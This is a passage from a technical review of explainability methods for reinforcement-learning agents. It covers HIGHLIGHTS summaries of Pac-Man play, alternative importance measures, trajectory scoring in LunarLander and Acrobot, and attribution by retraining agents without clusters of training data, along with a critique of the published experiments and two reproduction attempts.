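The most important states in a task often resemble each other. In Pac-Man they tend to involve a nearby ghost, so HIGHLIGHTS could fill all five places with narrow escapes. Amir and Amir made a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which changes the replacement rule. It finds the state in the summary most similar to the new one and replaces that state's clip only if the new state is more important. This requires a measure of distance between states, such as the straight-line distance between their lists of features.

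Suppose the clips scoring 80, 64 and 52 all show a ghost closing in, the clip scoring 41 shows Pac-Man reaching a power pellet, and the clip scoring 30 shows him eating a ghost. A new state scoring 45 shows another ghost closing in and most resembles the clip scoring 52. HIGHLIGHTS would add the new state and remove the only clip of Pac-Man eating a ghost. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would reject the new state because 45 is lower than 52, which keeps the set more varied.

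The new rule is better at preserving variety than at adding it. Suppose a new kind of situation comes up with a score of 50, and the most similar clip in the summary is again the one with 52. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV rejects the new situation, even though the summary contains a clip with a score of only 30 and two others that are much like each other. The result also depends on which states filled the five places first.

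### When the worst action distorts the score

Importance depends only on the Q-values of the best and worst actions. If three actions have Q-values of 10, 9 and 8, the importance is 2. If they have Q-values of 10, 9 and −50, it is 60, even if the agent would never consider the third action. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem. It gets worse as the number of actions grows, because every state is then more likely to include a disastrous option. If an agent driving a car could switch off the engine at any time, nearly every moment on a motorway would look important.

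Researchers have also calculated importance in other ways. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtracted the average Q-value from the highest, which gives the expected loss from acting at random. *I Don't Think So* (2021) computes importance from the disagreement between two agents, but it also uses a version of HIGHLIGHTS that subtracts the second-highest Q-value from the highest. Taylor and colleagues tried the variance of the Q-values and their mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the mean). The table applies all of these measures to the two states above and to a state with only one good action.

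| Q-values | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus second | Highest minus average | Variance | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10, 9, −50 | 60 | 1 | 20.3 | 787 | 26.4 |
| 10, −50, −50 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 800 | 26.7 |

The variance and the mean absolute deviation barely distinguish the last two states, so they do little to limit the effect of a single terrible action. When Taylor and colleagues used them to time a teacher's advice in Pac-Man, neither gave significantly different results from the simple gap. The gap between the best and second-best actions ignores the −50 in the middle row, but this isn't always desirable. A driver who can avoid a collision equally well by braking or swerving has two good actions and one fatal one. The second-best gap would give this moment a very low score, although most viewers would want to see it.

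Whether the middle row is a false alarm or an emergency depends on how likely the agent is to take the third action, which can't be determined from the Q-values alone. The choice of measure should therefore depend on the task, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes that the definition of importance varies between environments.

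Some agents have no Q-values to compare. For these agents, a state can be treated as important when the policy strongly prefers a few actions, which requires only the probability of each action. Huang and colleagues tried both methods and found Q-values more reliable. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) points out that using action probabilities also fails completely for an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, because every state then counts as important. *Ranking Policy Decisions* avoids this problem by treating the policy as a black box.

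### When the agent misjudges the stakes

HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own estimates of its future reward. Suppose a badly trained car has not learned that stopping for pedestrians matters. At a crossing, it would give almost the same Q-value to braking and to driving on, so the crossing would have near-zero importance and be left out of the summary. Summaries would therefore be least reliable for badly trained agents, which most need checking. Torrey and Taylor could use the measure more safely because their teacher had finished learning the task.

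Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, so that a state can be chosen even if the agent being summarised gives it a low score. The scores would need rescaling first. *Value Alignment Verification* points out that the scale of rewards isn't fixed, so gaps between Q-values can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every importance score by ten without changing the best policy. The scale doesn't affect the ranking when HIGHLIGHTS compares the states of a single agent, but the agent with the largest rewards would dominate a plain average across agents.

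Huang and colleagues, by contrast, treated the agent's misjudgements as useful information. If a self-driving car's list of critical situations includes an empty crossing or leaves out red lights, a passenger can conclude that the car has misunderstood something basic and decline to ride in it. They tested this idea with 72 people using the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. They wrote the sets of critical states by hand, with at most one kind of error in each, and showed each set to a different group.

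People trusted the agent significantly less after seeing it take a wrong action in a critical state, but not after seeing a summary that left out a critical state or included an unimportant one. People who saw either of these last two errors tended to take control from the agent more often, but the evidence was weak, with only about a dozen people in each group. An omission is probably harder to notice than a visible mistake, especially in a task less familiar than Pong, so it would be risky to rely on viewers to spot what an incompetent agent's summary leaves out.

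Importance also drops once it is too late to act. If two ghosts have trapped Pac-Man in a corridor, every move ends the game, so the Q-values are nearly equal. The important state was the junction where Pac-Man chose that corridor. If the ghosts catch it more than ten states after the junction, the clip ends before the viewer learns that the choice was fatal.

It is possible to measure the real stakes directly. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, made agents take random actions for $n$ steps and recorded how much reward they lost on average:

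$$c(t,n;\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[R_\gamma]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma]$$

Here $R_\gamma$ is the discounted reward from time $t$ onwards, and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the same policy with its next $n$ actions replaced by random ones. They then compared this loss with quick estimates for agents that played Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. The estimate was the usual gap between the highest and lowest Q-values for one type of agent, and the gap between the logarithms of the highest and lowest action probabilities for the other.

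They describe the relationship between the estimates and the measured loss as noisy and weak. Some moments with high estimates involved almost no loss, and some with low estimates involved a large loss. The estimates still carried some information. In Beamrider, the Q-value gap just before the agent was destroyed was in the top 5% of all values in 22% of cases, over four times the rate expected by chance. For the agent with action probabilities, the figure was 47%.

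The direct measurement requires many simulated continuations from the same point. This makes it too slow to use while an agent is operating, but speed matters less for a summary prepared in advance. One could use Q-values to pick 50 candidates, measure the loss for each in the simulator, and keep the five with the largest losses. This would remove false alarms, but it wouldn't recover moments that the Q-values had missed. It would also overlook some of the agent's worst decisions, because random actions may be no worse than a disastrous choice, and the measured loss would then be small.

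### What viewers learned from Pac-Man clips

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average, so the first two were hard to tell apart, but the first was easy to tell from the last. Mechanical Turk participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the game scores hidden, and chose which agent they wanted to play on their behalf.

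The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler methods. Random drew clips evenly from the agent's games, and First took the earliest clips, as if the viewer had watched from the beginning until time ran out. The second experiment had 48 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and Random. Every participant judged all the agents with each of the three methods.

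The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct choice under two methods. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For instance, if people were right 60% of the time with random clips, their odds would be 1.5. With a method whose odds ratio relative to random clips was 2.38, their odds would be 3.57, so they would be right 78% of the time.

| Comparison | Participants | Odds ratio | Pairs of agents with a significant difference |
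|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against First | 40 | 12.09 | All three |
| HIGHLIGHTS against Random | 40 | 2.38 | 400 and 2,000 episodes only |
| HIGHLIGHTS against Random | 48 | 3.06 | All three |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against Random | 48 | 5.15 | All three |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS | 48 | 4.2 (hardest pair) | 200 and 400 episodes only |

HIGHLIGHTS had a large advantage over First partly because the opening clips were misleading. Participants who saw those clips did worst on the pair of agents that should have been easiest to tell apart. Participants often described the best agent as taking risks, and Amir and Amir suspect that it played more dangerously early in the game. Random is a fairer comparison. Compared with Random, HIGHLIGHTS had a small effect in the first experiment and a moderate one in the second, by the conventions the researchers used.

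In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS had a clear advantage over Random only on the pair of medium difficulty. This is plausible, since even random clips reveal a very large difference in skill, and few sets of five clips reveal a very small one. But when Amir and Amir combined the data from both experiments, HIGHLIGHTS did significantly better than Random on all three pairs.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most with the hardest pair of agents. After watching its clips, people often mentioned that a ghost had caught the weaker agent or that the stronger agent had eaten ghosts, so a few clips may explain much of the difference. The random clips could vary between participants, while the HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were apparently the same for everyone. Forty-eight people is a reasonable number for testing one set of clips, but their answers are weaker evidence about clips from another run of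 the algorithm, which might not have included the weaker agent's death.

Amir and Amir warn that people may give too much importance to single events like this unless the summary conveys how often they happen. Cluster weights convey this for typical behaviour, but HIGHLIGHTS has no equivalent. Its summaries of two agents could include identical clips of a narrow escape, even if such escapes happened once in one agent's game and constantly in the other's.

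Pac-Man may also be an unusually good game for this method. Eating a ghost is worth 200 points and an ordinary pellet only 10, so a skilled agent tends to do something visibly clever in high-importance states. If two delivery robots differed mainly in how efficiently they crossed easy terrain, clips of their most important moments might not show which was better.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the first experiment, participants chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with Random on the pair of medium difficulty, but were no more confident. Their accuracy did not differ significantly on the other two pairs, yet they were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS on one and with Random on the other. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS again made people more accurate than Random did, but not more confident. On the easiest pair, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made people more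 confident than HIGHLIGHTS did, but not significantly more accurate.

Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out. Asking people whether a summary gave them a clear picture of an agent is therefore a poor test of the summary.

When participants compared two summaries of the same agent, they tended to find HIGHLIGHTS more helpful than Random, but in both experiments the preference was significant only for the best-trained agent. One explanation is that a skilled agent has more abilities to show. Another, which Amir and Amir also raise, is that the weaker agents had less accurate Q-values and so produced worse summaries. HIGHLIGHTS has since become a common baseline. For example, *From Actions to Words* (2025) compares it with text summaries.

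### Scoring whole trajectories

Amir and Amir proposed, as future work, calculating importance for a whole trajectory instead of a single state. Clifford F and colleagues, in *Know your Trajectory*, published a method for this in December 2025. They multiply the importance of each state by a second factor, $R(s,a)$, and average the result over the trajectory $\tau$:

$$I_\tau=\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\left[\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-\min_{a'}Q(s,a')\right]\times R(s,a)$$

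The second factor, which they call the radical term, is meant to capture how committed the agent is to reaching its goal. They tried five versions:

- Naive normalisation is $(Q(s,a)-\mu_Q(s))/\sigma_Q(s)$, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen action's Q-value exceeds the average for that state.
- Bellman error is $|Q(s,a)-(r+\gamma Q(s',a'))|$, the difference between the Q-value and a new estimate based on the reward received and the next Q-value.
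- Entropy-based confidence is $1-H(\pi(s))/\log|\mathcal{A}|$, where $H(\pi(s))/\log|\mathcal{A}|$ is the evenness score from the Frogger study, calculated from the policy's probabilities for the actions $\mathcal{A}$.
- V-normalisation is $(V(s)-V_{\min})/(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$, the value of the state rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- V-goal is $|V(s)/V(s_{\text{final}})|$, the value of the state divided by the value of the final state.

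They also tried a sixth, based on how much the policy's probabilities differ from a reference distribution, but dropped it because the results depended heavily on the reference and there was no principled way to choose one.

Averaging importance over a trajectory can obscure a decisive moment. A 100-step trajectory with an importance of 60 at one decisive step and 1 at every other step has an average of 1.59. It ranks below a trajectory with a constant importance of 2, where little depends on any single action. HIGHLIGHTS would pick the first trajectory.

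Clifford F and colleagues tested the scores in two simulated tasks. In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land on a pad, and in Acrobot, a two-link arm has to swing its free end above a line. They collected trajectories throughout training, so the pool contained both good and bad attempts. They then ranked the trajectories by each score and calculated the average reward and length of the top five.

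| Second factor | LunarLander reward | LunarLander steps | Acrobot reward | Acrobot steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (classic importance) | 116.87 | 1,000 | −69.0 | 70.0 |
| Naive normalisation | 188.12 | 433.2 | −69.0 | 70.0 |
| Bellman error | 117.37 | 1,000 | −69.8 | 70.8 |
| Entropy-based confidence | 121.27 | 871.0 | −72.2 | 73.2 |
| V-normalisation | 120.59 | 1,000 | −69.0 | 70.0 |
| V-goal | 207.13 | 319.2 | −67.8 | 68.8 |

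V-goal did best in both tasks. In LunarLander the difference is substantial, because the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation counts an episode as solved if it scores at least 200 points. The top five trajectories under classic importance all ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. They may show a craft that kept hovering, since a few bad actions can always crash a craft in the air, which gives every step high importance. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the related point that states with a large gap in Q-values are not necessarily ones an agent should aim for.

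In Acrobot, V-goal's advantage is 1.2 steps. The reward and length columns also contain the same information. According to the Farama Foundation's *Acrobot* documentation, every step earns a reward of −1 except the one that reaches the goal, which earns 0, so the total reward is 1 minus the number of steps.

### What happens when values are negative

Clifford F and colleagues say V-goal succeeds because it measures progress towards the goal. That interpretation works if values are positive and rise along the way. For example, if the final state has a value of 10, a distant state with a value of 2 gets a factor of 0.2, and a nearby state with a value of 9 gets 0.9.

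In Acrobot, however, values are negative because the agent loses a point at each step. A state from which the agent expects to lose 4 more points has a value of −4, and a state just before the goal has a value of about −1. Dividing each value by −1 gives a factor of 4 for the distant state and 1 for the near one, so the factor is largest far from the goal. At the goal, the agent has no more points to lose, so the true value is 0 and cannot be used as the divisor.

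In the formula, "final" could mean the last state of each trajectory or one fixed goal state, and the effect on a ranking depends on which is meant. The table shows the average factor under each reading for three invented trajectories, with −1 as the value of the fixed goal state.

| Trajectory | Values along the way | Divided by its own last value | Divided by −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick success | −4, −3, −2, −1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
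| Slow success | −4, −4, −4, −3, −2, −1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Failure | −4, −4, −4, −4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

If the gaps between Q-values were the same everywhere, V-goal would rank the slow success above the quick one under both readings, and under the second it would rank the failure above both. Its small advantage in Acrobot must therefore come from something else, perhaps the Q-value gaps or errors in the estimated values. The researchers had to approximate those values by grouping continuous states into a limited number of categories.

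LunarLander has both positive and negative rewards, including 100 points for a safe landing and −100 for a crash. If the final value is 100, a state with a value of −50 gets a factor of 0.5, the same as a state with a value of 50. V-normalisation handles negative values correctly and increases towards the goal, yet its top five averaged 120.59, barely more than the 116.87 of classic importance. This makes it doubtful that closeness to the goal explains V-goal's result, especially as naive normalisation reached 188.12 without measuring closeness.

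### The best episodes need not be representative

Clifford F and colleagues say that their method can find the most representative behaviour in a large dataset, but their experiments instead test whether the top-ranked trajectories have high rewards. A pool collected throughout training contains many early failures, so its five best episodes may be very unusual. To show that these episodes represent the agent, the researchers would need to compare them with its usual behaviour, for instance by measuring how much of the pool resembles them.

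Sorting the pool by reward is a much simpler way to find the episodes with the highest reward. In LunarLander, the top five would by definition average at least 207.13. The importance score might still be useful if it picked out something that total reward misses, but an experiment that uses total reward as its measure can't show this.

Their second test checks whether the agent could have done better. At each state in a highly ranked trajectory, the agent is made to take a different action and then continue with its usual policy. For the trajectory chosen with V-goal, all the alternatives took longer in Acrobot and earned less in LunarLander. For the one chosen with classic importance, some alternatives were better than the original.

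The procedure for choosing the trajectory favours this result. Clifford F and colleagues rank the pool, then select whichever of the few highest-ranked trajectories has the highest reward or shortest length. Most changes to an unusually good episode will make it worse, whether or not the ranking had any merit. V-goal also started with better candidates than classic importance did, which left less room for improvement. A fairer test would pick at random from the top-ranked trajectories. It would also rerun the agent from each state with its original action, to separate the effect of the action from good luck in the recorded episode.

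Such comparisons can still help a viewer, because they show what would have followed from a different choice. Clifford F and colleagues acknowledge that most of a fully trained agent's trajectories are nearly equal in quality, which makes the comparisons less informative. For such agents, they suggest looking for the few critical states within a single trajectory and generating alternatives only from those. The method would then return to scoring individual moments, as HIGHLIGHTS does.

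## Finding influential training trajectories by retraining without them

Importance scores can identify the junction where a car's choice matters most, but not which training recordings led it to make that choice. The most direct way to find out is to retrain the agent without some of the recordings and see whether it acts differently.

Deshmukh and colleagues built their attribution method on this test. They aim to find, for a given state, the smallest set of training trajectories whose absence changes the agent's action. Suppose the submarine in Seaquest moves left, but would have moved right if trained without twelve recordings of enemies approaching from the left. Those twelve recordings would be the explanation.

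Finding the smallest set by testing every candidate is impractical, because each test takes a complete training run. For the 60 grid trajectories, testing even just the sets of three or fewer would take 36,050 runs. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore remove one cluster of similar trajectories at a time, which took ten runs for the grid.

The method is also limited to offline agents. An online agent that lacked some of its early experience would act differently afterwards and so collect different data. It would then be hard to tell whether a change in its behaviour was due to the missing trajectories or the new ones.

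### The five steps

1. Turn each training trajectory into an embedding.
2. Sort the embeddings into clusters.
3. Calculate a data embedding, a single list of numbers that stands for a whole collection of trajectories. Do this for the full training data and for what remains after removing each cluster.
4. Train a new agent on each reduced collection. Its policy is the explanation policy for the missing cluster.
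5. Compare the explanation policies' actions with the original agent's action, and attribute that action to one cluster.

The first two steps are the same as for finding typical trajectories. For the third, Deshmukh and colleagues add up the embeddings $\mathbf{t}_i$ of all the trajectories in the collection and divide by a constant $M$. They then apply the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1:

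$$\bar{\mathbf{s}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \mathbf{t}_i,\qquad \bar{d}_j=\frac{\exp(\bar{s}_j/T_{\text{soft}})}{\sum_k \exp(\bar{s}_k/T_{\text{soft}})}$$

The formula uses a sum, so the order of the trajectories doesn't matter. The temperature $T_{\text{soft}}$ controls how strongly the largest numbers dominate the result.

The fourth step uses the same learning algorithm, starting network weights and other settings as the original agent's training, so the missing cluster is the only deliberate difference.

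The last step has two stages. The first compares the action of each explanation policy $\pi_j$ with that of the original policy and keeps the clusters for which the difference is largest. If several clusters tie, the second stage picks the one whose removal changes the data embedding least:

$$K=\arg\max_j\, d_A\big(\pi_{\text{orig}}(s),\pi_j(s)\big),\qquad c_{\text{final}}=\arg\min_{k\in K} W\big(\bar{d}_{\text{orig}},\bar{d}_k\big)$$

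Here $d_A$ is some measure of distance between actions and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. If we picture each data embedding as a row of piles of sand, $W$ is the least work needed to reshape one row into the other, where work depends on how much sand moves and how far. The second stage is meant to keep to the original aim of finding the smallest change to the data.

### An attribution by hand

Suppose we train a second agent on the ten rollouts, A to J, from the earlier clustering example. Their clusters are the short routes (A to F), the detours (G to I) and J on its own. In one cell, the second agent moves down, and we want to know why.

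The ten embeddings add up to (44, 32). Dividing by $M=10$ gives (4.4, 3.2), and the softmax of this with a temperature of 1 is (0.769, 0.231), which is the data embedding of the full collection. The table shows the same calculation after removing each cluster, and invented actions for the three explanation policies. Each embedding has only two numbers, so the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the first numbers.

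| Removed | Sum of the rest | Data embedding | Distance from full data | Action in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (44, 32) | (0.769, 0.231) | 0 | Down |
| A to F | (32, 18) | (0.802, 0.198) | 0.034 | Right |
| G, H, I | (17, 23) | (0.354, 0.646) | 0.414 | Down |
| J | (39, 23) | (0.832, 0.168) | 0.063 | Right |

If any two different actions count as equally far apart, removing A to F and removing J tie for the largest change in action. The rule excludes the detours because the agent moves down with or without them. Of the two remaining clusters, A to F has the smaller data distance, so the rule attributes the action to those short routes.

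This is the wrong answer if the aim is to find the smallest set. Removing J alone changes the action, yet the rule attributes the action to six trajectories. Softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers in a list. A to F together add 12 to the first number and 14 to the second, a difference of 2, while J adds 5 and 9, a difference of 4. A large cluster can therefore have a small data distance, so the tie-break does not reliably measure how much data is missing.

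### The main experiments

Removing a cluster changed the agent's action in one to seven of the grid's 49 cells. Deshmukh and colleagues also compared the agents' estimates of the expected total reward from the start. The original agent's estimate was 0.3061, and every explanation policy's estimate was lower. The largest drop, to 0.2857, came from removing a cluster of journeys to a goal through the middle of the grid. That cluster also received 37.5% of the attributions, so the two measures agree reasonably well here.

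In one example, the agent moves right from cell (1,1). Only one of the three trajectories presented as the explanation passes through that cell. The other two can still affect the action because values spread backwards along a path. A trajectory that records the last few moves to a goal raises the value of the cells before them, and eventually the value of cells it never visits.

In the submarine game, the method attributed a leftward move to recordings in which the submarine turns to face enemies coming from the left. For the running robot HalfCheetah, it linked a set of six joint torques to recordings of the robot getting up from the floor. The method is useful here because few people could interpret the torques themselves.

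Deshmukh and colleagues say that the original policy's value estimate matches or exceeds those of the explanation policies in all three environments, but their tables show exceptions in two. In HalfCheetah, the original estimate was 131.5, while three of the ten policies retrained without a cluster had higher estimates of 133.5, 135.7 and 138.8. In Seaquest, two of the eight retrained policies also had higher estimates than the original.

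### From single decisions to a global account

An attribution explains one action in one state. To describe the agent as a whole, Deshmukh and colleagues repeat the attribution for many states and count how often actions are attributed to each cluster. These counts could also guide a summary of the training data. For example, a summary of three trajectories could show one from each of the three most frequent clusters, with the frequencies in the captions. In Seaquest, those three clusters account for 69% of the attributions.

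In the grid, one cluster received 50% of the attributions, another 37.5% and a third 12.5%, and the other seven received none. These figures are all multiples of 12.5%, so they may come from as few as eight decisions. The Seaquest percentages fit a total of 124 decisions, and the HalfCheetah percentages fit 280.

Attribution frequency, like the weight of a cluster of rollouts, depends on which states are counted. Counting states from the agent's normal operation would indicate which data shape its everyday behaviour, while counting states spread evenly over the grid would give remote corners as much weight as the main route. Each decision also counts equally, regardless of its consequences. A cluster that keeps the agent out of lava in a single cell could therefore have a frequency close to zero even if it prevents the agent's worst failure.

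The tie-break can leave such a cluster with no attributions. This happened to the "falling into the lava" cluster, even though removing it changed the agent's action in seven cells and no other removal changed more. Its data distance was 0.17, compared with 0.0005 for the cluster with the most attributions, so it would have lost almost any tie.

### What the Seaquest attributions depend on

The table below lists the published Seaquest results in order of data distance. The second column is the estimated total reward from the start after removing the cluster, compared with 86.0 for the original agent.

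| Cluster removed | Value estimate | Actions changed | Data distance | Share of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.3 | 92.5% | 0.20 | 31% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92.5% | 0.31 | 26% |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92.5% | 0.48 | 11% |
| 4 | 58.2 | 89.9% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 6 | 70.9 | 92.4% | 0.70 | 10% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94.0% | 0.90 | 3% |
| 1 | 57.6 | 89.8% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 92.3% | 1.00 | 4% |

The following analysis is not from Deshmukh and colleagues, but it raises doubts about what the attributions mean. Removing any cluster changes about 90% of the agent's actions, so the first stage of the rule hardly separates the clusters. The shares of attributions instead follow data distance, with smaller distances tending to go with larger shares. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.92, where −1 would mean exactly opposite order.

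The tie-break can't be the full explanation. If any two different actions counted as equally far apart, cluster 5 would win all its ties and so receive at least 92.5% of the attributions, instead of 31%. Deshmukh and colleagues say only that they assume some distance between actions. They may have used the difference between the actions' code numbers, which would produce fewer ties but be arbitrary, because the numbers are only labels.

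The same pattern appears in their results for Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The four clusters with the smallest data distances received 86% of the attributions. The top two clusters, which show the loss of a life and shots from the right corner, are also the two whose removal changes the data embedding least, but Deshmukh and colleagues take their high ranking as a sign that the method works, because both show important parts of the game.

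They also trained a second Seaquest agent with a different learning algorithm. The same two clusters received the most attributions (32% and 24%), which they take as evidence that the method is reliable across algorithms. But data distance doesn't depend on the algorithm, so a rule that relies heavily on it would give similar results for any agent trained on the same data. The percentages of changed actions are also identical for the two agents, to four decimal places, in all eight clusters. That is very unlikely for agents trained separately, and suggests a copying error in one of the tables.

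Different clusters stand out in the value estimates. Removing cluster 3 reduces the estimate from 86.0 to 3.0, by far the largest effect in the table, although it has the smallest share of attributions. Removing cluster 5 or 7, which together account for 57% of attributions, raises the estimate slightly.

Cluster 5 contains recordings of the submarine bursting after a collision, which may explain the rise. An agent that has seen fewer collisions could easily expect more reward than it would get. These figures are the agents' own estimates, not scores from games they played, so a higher figure doesn't prove that an agent plays better, and the fall to 3.0 might be the result of a failed training run. Finding out would require having the agents play the game.

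### The missing comparison with random groups

Measured by how often their actions differ, the explanation policies resemble the original agent barely more than a random agent would. The 92% change in actions was in Seaquest, which has 18 actions (nine joystick positions, with or without firing), so two agents choosing at random would disagree 94.4% of the time. In Breakout, which has four actions, random agents would disagree 75% of the time, and the explanation policies disagreed with the original between 67% and 76% of the time.

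The changed actions also lower the expected score only slightly. Deshmukh and colleagues calculated how much the original agent's Q-values differ between its own choice and that of each explanation policy. In Seaquest the average difference was between 1.6 and 1.9 points, or about 2% of the 86 points expected from the start. Many of the changes may therefore be swaps between actions with almost equal Q-values.

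Such swaps can happen without removing any data. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied agents based on deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate Q-values, as they learned to play Atari games. A single training update typically changed the agent's preferred action in about 10% of states. In Pong, each update still changed it in about 5% of states after the agent's performance had stopped improving.

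Few people would expect an agent's actions to change so quickly. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000. The changes continued when the researchers trained on data from a fixed policy, so they don't depend on the agent's behaviour changing the data. They became much rarer with a training method that widens the gaps between the Q-values of different actions. The Seaquest agents used another algorithm, which may be either more stable or less stable.

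Deshmukh and colleagues did not report two controls that would show how much of the 92% comes from removing the cluster. One is to retrain on the full data with a different random seed, which measures how much the training process varies by itself. The other is to retrain without random groups of trajectories, each as large as the cluster. If removing a cluster of 90 trajectories changes 92% of actions and removing 90 random ones changes 91%, the content of the cluster hardly matters. If removing the random ones changes only 30%, the cluster is influential.

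Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, ran a version of the second control in the driving simulator CARLA. Their agent stores its Q-values in a table with a separate entry for each state and action, rather than in a neural network, so one can replay the whole training log with some steps left out and calculate the effect exactly. They removed single steps labelled as bad experiences, such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian.

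On the hardest driving task, the agent reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. When retrained without the bad experiences from the final stage of training, it never reached the goal. It also failed every time when Irfan and colleagues kept those experiences but removed the penalties attached to them. That version learned from as many steps as the original, so a shortage of data can't explain its failure.

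They then examined 47 decisions, each taken shortly before one of the altered agents failed. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that made the original agent change its choice. They found such a group in all 47 cases, and in 46 of them the agent switched to the failing agent's action. A single experience was enough in 25 cases. The search covered only experiences in the same state and in the states that the two actions led to, so smaller groups could exist elsewhere.

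In one case, the agent steered left and braked at a junction where the altered agent drove straight on and left the road. The original agent's Q-value for steering left was 6.14 higher than for driving straight. A single step in training episode 435, in which the agent tried to drive straight and ended off the road, explained this preference. Without that step, driving straight had the higher Q-value, by 1.49. With the step but without its penalty, the Q-value for steering left was still higher, by 0.48. Most of the agent's preference for steering left therefore came from the penalty.

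When Irfan and colleagues removed the same number of other bad experiences at random, the decision never changed. They note that this is expected with a table, where a step affects a distant state only if its value passes through a chain of other entries. In a neural network, every training step adjusts weights that all states share, so random removals may have a large effect. In a more demanding control, they removed ordinary, unpenalised attempts at the same action in the same state. This changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which such attempts existed, so bad experiences weren't always the only data that influenced a decision.

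### Whether people agree with the attributions

Deshmukh and colleagues asked ten people who fully understood the grid to judge the explanations. In the first task, participants saw an action and chose the trajectory that best explained it. The options included trajectories the method had selected, one random trajectory and one from a different cluster. Across three questions, participants chose one of the method's trajectories 70% of the time.

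In the second task, participants marked every trajectory they considered relevant. On average, nine of the ten marked one of the method's two trajectories, but they often considered the other no more relevant than a random one.

These results measure how often people agreed with the method, not how accurate it is. Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the remaining 30% of answers as people failing to identify what influenced the agent, and conclude that attribution tools are necessary. That assumes the method was right whenever the two disagreed. If agreement is also taken as support for the method, no result of the study could count against it.

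Retraining may also explain little of the 70% figure. The trajectories shown are those in the cluster that best match the situation, and people probably find a trajectory more convincing when it passes near the agent. A fairer test would include equally well-matched trajectories from a cluster whose removal didn't change the agent's action.

### Two attempts to reproduce the results

Two groups repeated the work in 2024. The published code covered only the grid, so both had to write their own programs for the other environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who also found that some settings were missing, added Breakout and another Atari game, Q*Bert. They tested four claims:

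- Agents trained on fewer trajectories have a lower value estimate for the starting state. This held only in part, which fits the exceptions in the original tables.
- Trajectories in the same cluster share a recognisable behaviour. This also held only in part, because of the clustering problems described earlier.
- Trajectories far from the agent's current state can influence its decision. They found partial support for this and added a numerical measure, because the original evidence was mostly a few chosen examples.
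- People can identify the trajectories behind a decision. They could not support this claim, given how limited the original study was.

Their own study of the last claim had 20 participants and found agreement rates of 72.5% and 63%, similar to the original 70%. It used the same basic approach, so it has the same problem of treating the method's answer as correct.

The method did best in the grid and worst in HalfCheetah and Q*Bert. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' tables for Q*Bert and Breakout, removing the cluster with the most attributions changed 0% of the agent's actions. This can happen under the published rule because, if no removal changes an action, all the clusters tie with a distance of zero and one is chosen by the tie-break. A cluster whose removal never changes an action can be chosen only through such a tie, so its attributions come from decisions that didn't depend on any single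 cluster.

An easy correction is to report that no cluster was responsible if no removal changes the action. The method could also ignore trivial changes by counting a cluster as responsible only if removing it leads to an action with a clearly lower Q-value under the original agent.

Feng and colleagues, whose verdict was more favourable, added a ranking of the trajectories within each cluster. This makes it easier to choose which few to show in a summary, because an attributed cluster is usually too large to watch. The Seaquest clusters averaged about 90 trajectories and the HalfCheetah clusters 100. However, the ranking doesn't establish that removing only those few would have changed the decision. Testing that would require retraining without them.

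A comparison with random groups, in the same environments, would provide better evidence than either study's overall verdict.

### The cost of retraining

The three main experiments required 28 explanation policies in addition to the three original agents. Once these policies are trained, explaining another decision takes almost no computation, since one only has to look up what each policy would do in that state. However, the explanation policies have to be trained again for every new version of the agent that learns from new data.

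Removing single trajectories would give more precise explanations, but Seaquest alone would then need 717 runs instead of eight. Proper controls would also require many more runs. Twenty random groups for each of the eight Seaquest clusters would add 160, although clusters of similar size could share groups.

Rishav and colleagues train a separate small model to imitate each behaviour they find in the trajectories, instead of retraining the agent on reduced data. In the submarine game, for example, they identified behaviours for moving left, moving right, filling up with oxygen and getting killed. To explain an action, they look for the model whose prediction is closest to what the agent did.

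This method explains an action differently, by finding the behaviour it most resembles. Suppose an agent turns away from lava because its training data contained many falls into it. A model that imitates those falls would predict a step into the lava, so it would match the agent's action poorly. The method would probably attribute the action to recordings of another agent turning away, even if the falls had taught the first agent more. Retraining without the falls could reveal their influence.

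### When a decision depends on several clusters

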